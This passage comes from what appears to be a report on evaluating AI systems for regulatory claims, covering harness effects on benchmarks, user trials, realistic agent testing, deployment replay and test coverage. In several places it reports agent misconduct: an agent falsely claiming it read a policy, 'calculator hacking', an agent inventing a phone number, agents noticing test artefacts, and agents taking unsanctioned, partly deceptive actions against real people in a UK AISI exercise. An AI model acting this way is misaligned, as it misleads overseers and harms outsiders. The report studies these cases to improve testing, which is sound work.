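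The lower score, 62.7%, comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score, 99.9%, comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The runs also used different reasoning effort, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. At max effort, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, so the harness accounts for a gap of 36 to 45 points. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

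OpenAI had already described the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was defending its own model's low score, so its explanation calls for some caution, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support it.

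Comparisons between models are misleading when they ignore differences in the harness. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

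ARC Prize treats Astra's two scores as measures of different things: how models compare under identical conditions, and how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. A regulator assessing a product needs results from tests that use the same software as the product. If the refund company connects the model in a way that discards its reasoning after each step, customers won't get the performance behind the higher score. Benchmarks can also overstate performance in use. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), a developer's post that offers arguments rather than measurements, points out that most benchmark harnesses are minimal. A model that does well in one may struggle with long instructions and dozens of tools.

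### The people who use it

Most benchmarks leave out the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference that makes when people ask a language model about their symptoms. In the Oxford-led trial, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios written by three doctors, as if the events were happening to them. They then named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, and collected 600 responses for each group.

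When the researchers gave the models the full scenario and asked directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

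In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Users then often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model made. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

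Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that exam accuracy was largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient instead, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real users. Benchmarks such as τ-bench also use simulated customers, so their scores may not predict how a system performs with real ones.

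The participants weren't ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are afraid. The models are also old. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has since moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's products. The finding that exam questions don't predict results with users is more likely to hold, but somebody would have to repeat the trial to know.

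Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

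The language models were chosen because they had done well on biology benchmarks, but they made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The benchmark results may not have carried over because beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong, and because text is a poor way to teach manual skills.

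The lack of a detectable difference does not show that language models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with language models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. There were also signs of some benefit. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others.

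Participants used the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered between June and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the study. Specialised biology tools released since then make fewer errors in some of this work, and beginners will probably get better at using language models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

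Beginners gained much more from language models when the tasks were done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised beginners' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to the level of the models alone. So adding people to a test doesn't always remove a model's advantage. The loss in the medical trial came from conversation, and some of the loss in the laboratory probably came from the physical work. A regulator has to find out what a particular product's users will do with its answers.

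### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) criticises reliance on them but attributes their popularity to their being standardised, scalable and reproducible across models and over time. An evaluator can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out and again after every update. The laboratory trial took 153 people and 39 sessions to produce one comparison, and newer models were on the market by the time it appeared. Running a benchmark can still be expensive, however. The Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

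Benchmark scores are comparable only if every model is tested with the same setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, runs every model through one simple harness for this reason. A uniform harness may suit some models better than others, but it prevents score differences caused by one provider tuning its software more than another.

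Benchmarks work best for screening. Microsoft recommends them for ruling out models that clearly can't do the job and for catching new versions that perform worse than the old ones. If the refund agent's model scored 85% and its replacement scores 70% in the same harness, the provider has good reason to investigate before releasing the replacement to customers. Low scores also need checking, since GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed a screening test on ARC-AGI-3 largely because of two settings.

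### When a score can support a regulatory claim

A score is good evidence for a claim that covers only what the benchmark tests. Suppose the provider of the hiring system claims that it reads an applicant's years of experience correctly from 97% of CVs. The provider draws 2,000 CVs at random from the applications that employers received last year, has two people determine the correct answer for each, keeps the CVs out of training and tests the complete product as sold. The benchmark then matches actual use in its tasks, their proportions and the software, so a regulator could reasonably rely on the score for this claim until the product or the applicants change. The score would not be evidence that the system rejects few qualified people.

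For a wider claim, the provider needs to show that the score has predicted the outcome before. For example, it might have results from ten earlier versions showing that higher benchmark scores went with fewer wrongful rejections at real employers. Few providers are likely to have such a record. Bean, Payne and colleagues looked for this kind of link in their trial but didn't find one for medical exam questions. Such a link can also weaken once a provider starts training its models to do well on the benchmark.

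A claim that a model can't do something dangerous may be wrong because faulty tests or a restrictive harness lowered its score. The elicitation that the EU Code requires should therefore cover the harness as well as the prompt, and the provider should check that the tasks are solvable. A benchmark that overstates what beginners could achieve is less of a problem here, because the error leads to too much precaution.

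When people act on a system's output, a benchmark score can't replace a test with those people. Many healthcare products reach patients without such a test. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices in the United States, which found that most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested. This suggests that untested devices may be more likely to be recalled, but to confirm it one would also need to know how many of the devices that weren't recalled had skipped clinical testing.

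The US government requires more than benchmark scores for AI that its own agencies use. Ho and colleagues note that agencies must test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deployment, and that their contracts must allow this. Private buyers have no such protection. One leading law school nearly signed a licence for an AI product that prohibited any "test or review" of it, and got the restriction removed only in last-minute negotiations. A buyer that accepted such a clause would have to rely on the vendor's scores alone.

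## How to build a test that resembles real use

After meeting in late 2025, members of the International Network agreed that evaluators should test whole systems, but they had not settled on the best way to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, summarises their position in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore AISI's July 2026 guide offers a sequence of steps that the refund agent's testers could follow.

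### From operating conditions to a score

Testers start by describing the operating conditions. For the refund agent, they would write down who sends requests and in which languages, how many arrive at once, which tools the agent can use, and when staff step in. Singapore AISI would also have them ask how each feature could fail, which safeguards exist, and what would happen if a safeguard failed. Testers also list the ways tools can fail, such as returning garbled output or not responding.

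Testers reproduce the conditions of real use by reaching the system the way customers do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier sessions. If customers often return to a request after three days, a test that starts a fresh conversation each time can't show whether the system mixes up the old request and the new one.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The test used 12 routine tasks, including onboarding staff, booking flights and handling refunds, in which an agent might leak sensitive information without anyone attacking it. The institutes connected the agents to email, databases and calendars through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. They left irrelevant files and old records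 in place because an agent in a real company also has to decide what to read.

Small details can make a test look artificial. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), agents in an earlier exercise tended to assume that the whole scenario was artificial when they saw addresses such as bob@example.com. The two institutes running the new test therefore replaced placeholder names and disguised file paths that pointed to a test machine.

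The tasks should come from the system's actual work, and the users should behave like its actual users. In the joint test, another language model played the user and gave short answers, so the agent had to ask for any information it needed. The customer in the refund task had an internal risk flag that changed the required procedure. The agent had to confirm the customer's identity and follow that procedure without revealing the flag.

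Realistic test data is hard to find. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singaporean project that matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Most of the organisations had little historical data to test with. A hospital could use past records to test a tool that summarises medical reports. For a road safety chatbot, the testers had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot relies on. These questions will mostly be ones the document answers, but drivers will also ask about things it leaves out. The organisers chose not to see any test results, so the pilot shows how firms test but not whether their tests predicted failures.

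Testers also have to isolate the test from live services. For example, the refund agent's payment tool can record each attempted payment without sending money. Some services are difficult to copy, and the joint test used a real workspace for Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Scoring should cover the steps as well as the outcome. An agent may refund the right customer but read 40 other customers' records on the way. If the agent has to follow a fixed procedure, testers can check the exact order of its actions. Singapore AISI warns that this check can mislead for a more open-ended agent, which may reach the right result by another route. For such agents, testers should instead check milestones and the final state of the records. Testers should also compare what an agent did with what it claims to have done. In one run of the institutes' first round, an agent couldn't open a data-sharing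 policy, reported that it had read the policy, and then followed one it had invented.

Baek and colleagues gave each task between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, which a judge model applied to the full record of each run. Where possible, they worded the criteria as questions of fact, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything "sensitive". If the agent never sent the email, the criterion didn't apply. Without that rule, an agent that failed at the first step would look safe.

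Judge models make mistakes too. In the first round, people checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge 18% of the time on safety, compared with 6% or 7% on correctness. One common error was counting it as a leak when the agent read sensitive information but disclosed nothing.

Testers also need something to compare a score with. Singapore AISI suggests naming the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fixing and retesting the system whenever one occurs. For everything else, testers can compare the system with its previous version or with people doing the same job.

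The last step is to record every remaining difference from real use. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a test environment as a list of eight parts:

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

These are the system under test, the environment model, the boundary around the test, the inputs that testers can vary, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the records kept, and the residual risk, which includes whatever the test left out. Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand, where contact with people and untested combinations of delays remain residual risks. They also require that a claim be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Under this rule, a test using only single-holder accounts would give the refund provider weak evidence about misdirected payments, however many requests it covered. It would help a regulator if testers noted whether each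 recorded difference makes the result look better or worse.

### The same tasks in two environments

The two institutes each designed six of the tasks and built their own test environment. Each then ran all 12 tasks ten times with the same three anonymous agents, for a total of 720 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
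|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Agent B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Agent C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Scores in the two environments differ by at most five points in every comparison except one. On Singapore's tasks, agent B scored 58.3% in one environment and 35.0% in the other. It handled data safely in nearly every run in both, so the gap comes from how often it did the tasks correctly. Trouble with just two of the six tasks could explain the gap. Singapore's figures for the Korean tasks leave out 17 runs that hit a step limit, and counting those runs as failures would lower the figures by one to three points.

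A test that checks only whether an agent completes its tasks can miss unsafe behavior. When agent A ran the Korean tasks in Singapore's environment, it met every correctness criterion in 40 runs but broke at least one data-handling rule in 28 of them.

The first round, which Singapore AISI reported in January 2026, produced much larger gaps between environments. The best agent was fully correct and safe in 39% of runs in Singapore's environment and 8% in Korea's, a difference the institutes attributed to set-up. The gaps may have narrowed because the environments became more alike, but the tasks and some of the models also changed between rounds. A provider that reports a figure from a single environment can't say how much of it is due to the environment.

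### Five methods in order of realism

Testers can get closer to real use in several ways, starting with simulations and ending with trials on real people.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether the system can handle a whole conversation and its tools | How real people behave | Cheap to repeat; little risk if the tools are copies |
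| Replay of past conversations | How a new version answers things people really wrote | How people would have replied to the new answers | Needs private records; low risk if the tools are simulated |
| Running beside the live service without acting | How the system copes with today's requests, data and load | The effects of its answers and actions | A second service to run; live personal data to protect |
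| Limited release | How real users react and what happens next | Rare failures, and problems among people left out | Staff to watch and correct it; real harm to a few users |
| Supervised field trial | Effects on known participants, often against a comparison group | Behaviour once supervision ends | Slow and expensive; participants may be harmed |

Simulated users help testers compare versions of a system because they can repeat the same conversation many times. They also introduce errors. In the first Singapore–Korea round, the model playing the user sometimes invented details of the task or asked for extra work, and some simulated users described in the June report did not stay in their role. The Oxford-led medical trial showed that a good result with simulated users still needs to be checked with human users.

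#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the rate of each kind in the replayed conversations as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release.

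Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, and replay was closer on only 11 of the 20 kinds. Replay did better where behaviour had changed substantially, which is also where a regulator most needs a warning.

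The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The replay used real conversations, but its software differed from the software that runs ChatGPT.

Replayed conversations looked like ordinary use. A model asked to guess whether each record came from a test classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests.

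Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses when replaying about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had only basic information, a judge model mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and it may miss its own mistakes.

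Replay also misses a good deal. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the ChatGPT sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and each test covered only one reply. The paper also notes that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. It therefore presents the method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming.

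The larger problem for a regulator is that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough for a rough check on a provider's figures. The refund company has a different problem before its first release, because its records show customers writing to human staff, and people may write differently to a machine.

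#### From silent running to field trials

Running the agent silently beside the live service avoids the problem of old data. The refund agent would receive each request at the same time as a human colleague and decide what to do, but the software would block its payments. Testers could then compare the two decisions, although the colleague won't always be right. The method works best for single decisions. If the agent asks the customer for an order number, nobody answers, and if it cancels an order, the database still shows the order as open. After either step, the testers need a simulator again.

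In a limited release, the agent acts on a small share of real requests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably come to light only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so a small release will find some of them and miss others. If the company gives the agent 1% of its 20,000 monthly requests, the agent will handle 200 a month. Even if it misdirected 5 payments in 1,000, five times the claimed limit, the company would have a 37% chance of seeing no misdirected payments in the first month. A month without one is therefore weak evidence for the provider's claim.

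A supervised field trial can include a comparison group to show whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than staff. Its place at the end of the list is debatable. EU law generally requires participants to consent, and they know they are being watched, so they may behave less naturally than customers in a limited release.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers test an agent on one long real-world task instead of a large sample of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) classifies such tests by five criteria: how open the setting is, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may help, and whether evaluators study the agent's logs closely instead of computing one score. A test can count as an open-world evaluation without meeting all five. People may help only with obstacles unrelated to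 the ability being tested, such as a crashed server.

In a first trial, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details.

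The logs were more informative than the result, which a pass-or-fail score would have recorded as a success. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with the login details. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

The trial shows that an agent can do this, which is useful as an early warning to app stores. It doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that chance differences between runs could be larger than differences between agents. They wanted to find the best an agent can do, while the refund provider has to show what its agent typically does over thousands of requests, without a researcher nearby to help. The provider could still adopt several of their recommendations, especially doing trial runs beforehand, recording every human intervention, and publishing the logs.

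### Harm to people outside the test

A test on live services involves people who never agreed to it. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their trial runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They also mention an earlier project, AI Village, whose agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise that tested seven models with live internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, some of which involved deception. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed and UK AISI found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

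Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a failure rate for products on sale. Although the test's internet access was close to real conditions, the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most that the models could do. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, though agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions.

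UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it hadn't expected them to use it against people. It accepts that it was too slow to reconsider this risk as models improved. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because UK AISI wasn't monitoring the runs themselves. It now plans to monitor tests as they happen, check that tasks are solvable as intended, and require a reason for any internet access. Read-only access, such as OpenAI gave its tool simulator, would be a sensible compromise for many tests, though it can't show how outsiders would respond to an agent.

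### Realism and control

When nobody gets hurt, a test closer to real use often gives better evidence, as the medical trial's exam scores illustrate, but testers have less control over the conditions. If the refund agent misdirects 1% of payments in a simulation and 3% during a live week, the difference could be due to the customers, a slow database or a seasonal sale. In a simulation, testers can change one of these at a time. They can also stage a database failure a thousand times, whereas a field trial might go six months without one.

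Controlling the test also makes it easier to know the right answer. The Singapore and Korean institutes planted the sensitive data themselves, so they knew what each agent should have withheld. In live use, a company that sends a daughter's refund to her father may learn of the mistake only if somebody complains, which the father might not do.

How much realism a test needs depends on the claim it supports. A technical test is enough to show that the payment tool refuses an unknown card, and involving real customers would only add noise. Showing that customers understand the agent's questions requires real customers. The provider needs realistic tests to measure the failure rate in use and controlled tests to explain it.

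In OpenAI's study of its own forecasts, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the requests were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the replay software. They then kept the model and software fixed and changed only the source of the conversations. This comparison suggested that, with faithful software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The refund company could check its simulator in the same way by putting the requests from its silent run through it. If the agent's decisions differ from those in the silent run, the company should repair the simulator before relying on its failure rate.

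## Which situations a test must cover

Even with a faithful simulator, the refund company has to choose which requests to test. It can't test them all, because customers can phrase a request in endless ways and each request comes with a different order, account and payment history. Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests have examined. If the company lists 50 types of request and tests every one, its coverage is 100% even if the agent pays the wrong person every time. A regulator therefore needs the failure rate as well as the coverage.

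The coverage figure also depends on who drew up the list of situations. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to list all the categories and variations first and then select cases from each, with more edge cases for higher-risk systems. A situation missing from the list doesn't lower the figure, however dangerous it is. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving test that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. More drives of the same kind would not test that combination.

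### Choosing by frequency or by harm

To estimate how often the agent fails in use, testers should pick cases in the same proportions as customers send them. The simplest way is to draw logged requests at random. An automated train that has never run has no such log, so its testers need a model of the conditions it will meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) builds such a model from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate. For the train, these things include tracks, signals, weather and vehicles on crossing roads.

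Testers divide each of these into classes, such as gentle and sharp curves, and give every class a probability. Some probabilities depend on others. For example, high-speed lines have no tight curves, and skiers are unlikely in a hot, dry region. The modeller supplies the overall frequency of each class and the main dependencies, and algorithms calculate the rest. Tests drawn at random from the model can support a claim such as "the train detects 99.9% of obstacles", if the probabilities are roughly right. Wiesbrock would split the classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each, but he concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

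Random sampling is poor at finding rare dangers. Suppose 0.5% of refund requests come from customers who share a surname and postcode with another customer. The agent is most likely to pay the wrong person on these requests, but a random sample of 1,000 would include only about five. Testers who choose cases by severity of harm would write 300 such requests.

The results would support a narrow claim, such as that the agent asks for a second identifier whenever two customers match. They would not give the overall failure rate unless the testers weighted each kind of request by its share of real use. This method also tests only the dangers that somebody has thought of beforehand. The refund provider probably needs both sets of tests and should report their results separately, because a plain average would give neither the failure rate in real use nor the failure rate in dangerous cases.

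### Choosing by combination

Some failures happen only when several conditions coincide. NIST's 2010 guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* shows a program with a faulty line that runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Testers who change one value at a time might never reach it.

Suppose six conditions matter for the refund agent: the customer's language, the payment method, the reason for the refund, the type of account, the age of the order and the state of the database. If each has five possible values, there are $5^6$ or 15,625 combinations. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 375. Each test covers 15 of these, so at least 25 tests are needed.

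Twenty-five tests are enough. Suppose the values of each condition are numbered from 0 to 4, and there is one test for each of the 25 combinations of the first two conditions, $a$ and $b$. The other four conditions are set to $a+b$, $a+2b$, $a+3b$ and $a+4b$, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The values of any two conditions in a test determine $a$ and $b$, so no value pair occurs in two tests. Each test contains 15 pairs, so the 25 tests include all 375.

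The same tests include far fewer of the larger combinations:

| Conditions that must coincide | Possible combinations of values | Share included in the 25 tests | Fewest tests that include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 100% | 25 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 20% | 125 |
| 4 | 9,375 | 4% | 625 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.16% | 15,625 |

If the agent misdirects a payment only when the account is shared, the database is out of date and the customer paid by gift card, there is a four in five chance that none of the 25 tests includes that combination.

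How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a real failure. In a NASA database application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Pairs of values brought the total to 93%, and combinations of three brought it to 98%. NIST found no failure in the systems it studied that needed more than six conditions. But it warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and is not sufficient for mission-critical software. These findings come from conventional programs, where a fault sits in a particular branch of the code, and it isn't clear that they carry over to a trained model.

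*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examined whether combined changes cause failures that single changes do not, using four models that answer questions about photographs. The study altered the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths each. This gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed when each change was made alone failed under at least one combination. In one case, slight blurring and a few misread characters together changed the answer from black to brown, though neither did so alone. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

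With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise sets found only 51% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. That was better than random choice (40% to 46%) but worse than starting with the strongest alterations (61% to 68%). For three of the four models, starting with the combinations that had most often broken the other models found about 80%. Wan and Wang attribute the weak pairwise result to failures that depend on particular settings of four factors at once (the kind and strength of both alterations). When they reran the Qwen failures, about 90% recurred, so chance explains little of the gap. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might fail less often. Even so, the refund provider would be wise to keep every combination that broke an earlier version and test the next version on those first.

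A pairwise set lets testers claim that they have tried every pair of listed values, which is useful for finding faults. It doesn't show that each pair works, since the agent may pass once and fail the next time. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't reflect how often each value occurs in real use. In the 25 tests above, each payment method appears five times, so a method that 1% of customers use takes up a fifth of the tests. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial selection for this reason, and reports that in his own earlier experiments even a rough model of real frequencies gave much better estimates of accuracy.

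NIST also raises two practical difficulties. Testers have to reduce continuous quantities, such as the age of an order, to a few values, and they need to know the right result for every test, including the invented ones.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can also estimate how much of its system's use falls outside the situations it knows about. Suppose staff sort 1,000 logged requests into types and find that 40 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of an unseen type is then 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

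To see why, take one request out of the log at random and look for its type among the other 999. The type will be missing only if it appeared once in the full log, which is true of 40 requests out of 1,000. If requests arrive independently and the mix stays the same, the removed request is a fair stand-in for the next one to arrive. In general,

$$\hat{P}_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of requests. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing.

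At 20,000 requests a month, the company should expect about 800, or 4%, to be of types missing from its log. The agent may handle most of them well, so this gap in coverage could be far from the failure rate. If the company's tests include every type in the log, it can reasonably claim to have covered about 96% of use, even if hundreds of rare types remain unseen.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a type. If staff record only the reason for the refund, few types will appear only once. If they also record the language, payment method and age of the order, many more will. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors, where 14 activities became 78 situations once the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement were also recorded. As the definitions became finer, a larger share of use fell into situations with too few examples.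 With the finest definitions and a minimum of five examples, that share reached about 95%.

Pal and colleagues obtained a similar figure from hospital records sorted by diagnosis code, but the data covered only 275 admissions, so the result may reflect the small sample more than anything about hospitals. A provider could also get a reassuring figure by sorting requests into broad types. It should therefore fix the types before counting and explain why requests of the same type are alike in the ways that matter. Pal and colleagues also give a version that multiplies each situation's probability by the harm it could cause, so that a rare but dangerous gap isn't lost among trivial ones.

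In software testing, the estimate can measure remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated test will expose one. That bound applies to tests from the same generator. The refund agent's next request comes from a customer, so the bound is useful only if the test requests resemble what customers send.

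Testers also tend to check the estimate as they go and stop when it looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next request produces a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound remains valid whenever testers decide to stop. They might, for example, accept a 5% risk of stopping too early and test until the bound drops below 1%. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

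Failures already known to testers don't count towards the bound, because Li and colleagues assume the developer can fix them or plan for them. An agent that misdirects 5% of payments in one familiar way could pass, so the provider would have to report its rate of known failures alongside the bound. A repair made during testing could also introduce new failures that the earlier runs could not have revealed.

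The basic methods assume that requests are independent and come from an unchanging mix, but in a real business the mix changes. If the refund company starts accepting a new payment method in June, it can't tell from its May log how often customers will have trouble with it. A delivery strike might fill a week with nearly identical complaints, which are hardly independent. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose tasks differ from those in use, but this can't help with a change nobody anticipated. The company should recalculate the estimate regularly, and a regulator should treat the 4% as applying only to the period the log covers.

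### Declaring where a system may operate

Engineers of automated vehicles reduce the number of situations to test by defining the conditions in which a system may operate, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. These conditions are called its operational design domain. A shuttle restricted to one campus, in daylight and at low speed, needs no tests on snowy motorways, but it does need tests at the edges of its domain, at dusk or as rain begins, to show that it detects the change and stops safely.

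Singh and colleagues propose testing the system under its declared conditions, both in normal operation and with faults present. They connect this work with two standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a function even when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. UL 4600 sets out how to build an evidence-based safety argument for an autonomous product. Declaring a domain shortens the argument, but the provider still has to show that the system is safe inside it.

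The refund agent could have a fairly clear domain, such as refunds from one shop, in three languages, up to a fixed amount. A general assistant has no comparable domain, since the same person may ask it for a recipe, a tenancy agreement and advice about chest pain within an hour. The number of feature combinations also grows quickly. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework that searches for inputs on which language-model applications fail, treats testing all of its feature combinations as infeasible.

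The idea is also harder to apply to assistants than to vehicles. A shuttle can measure the light and its own speed, but an assistant has to infer from words whether a request is inside its domain. A parent, a nurse or someone in danger could ask "how much paracetamol is safe", and the right response differs for each.

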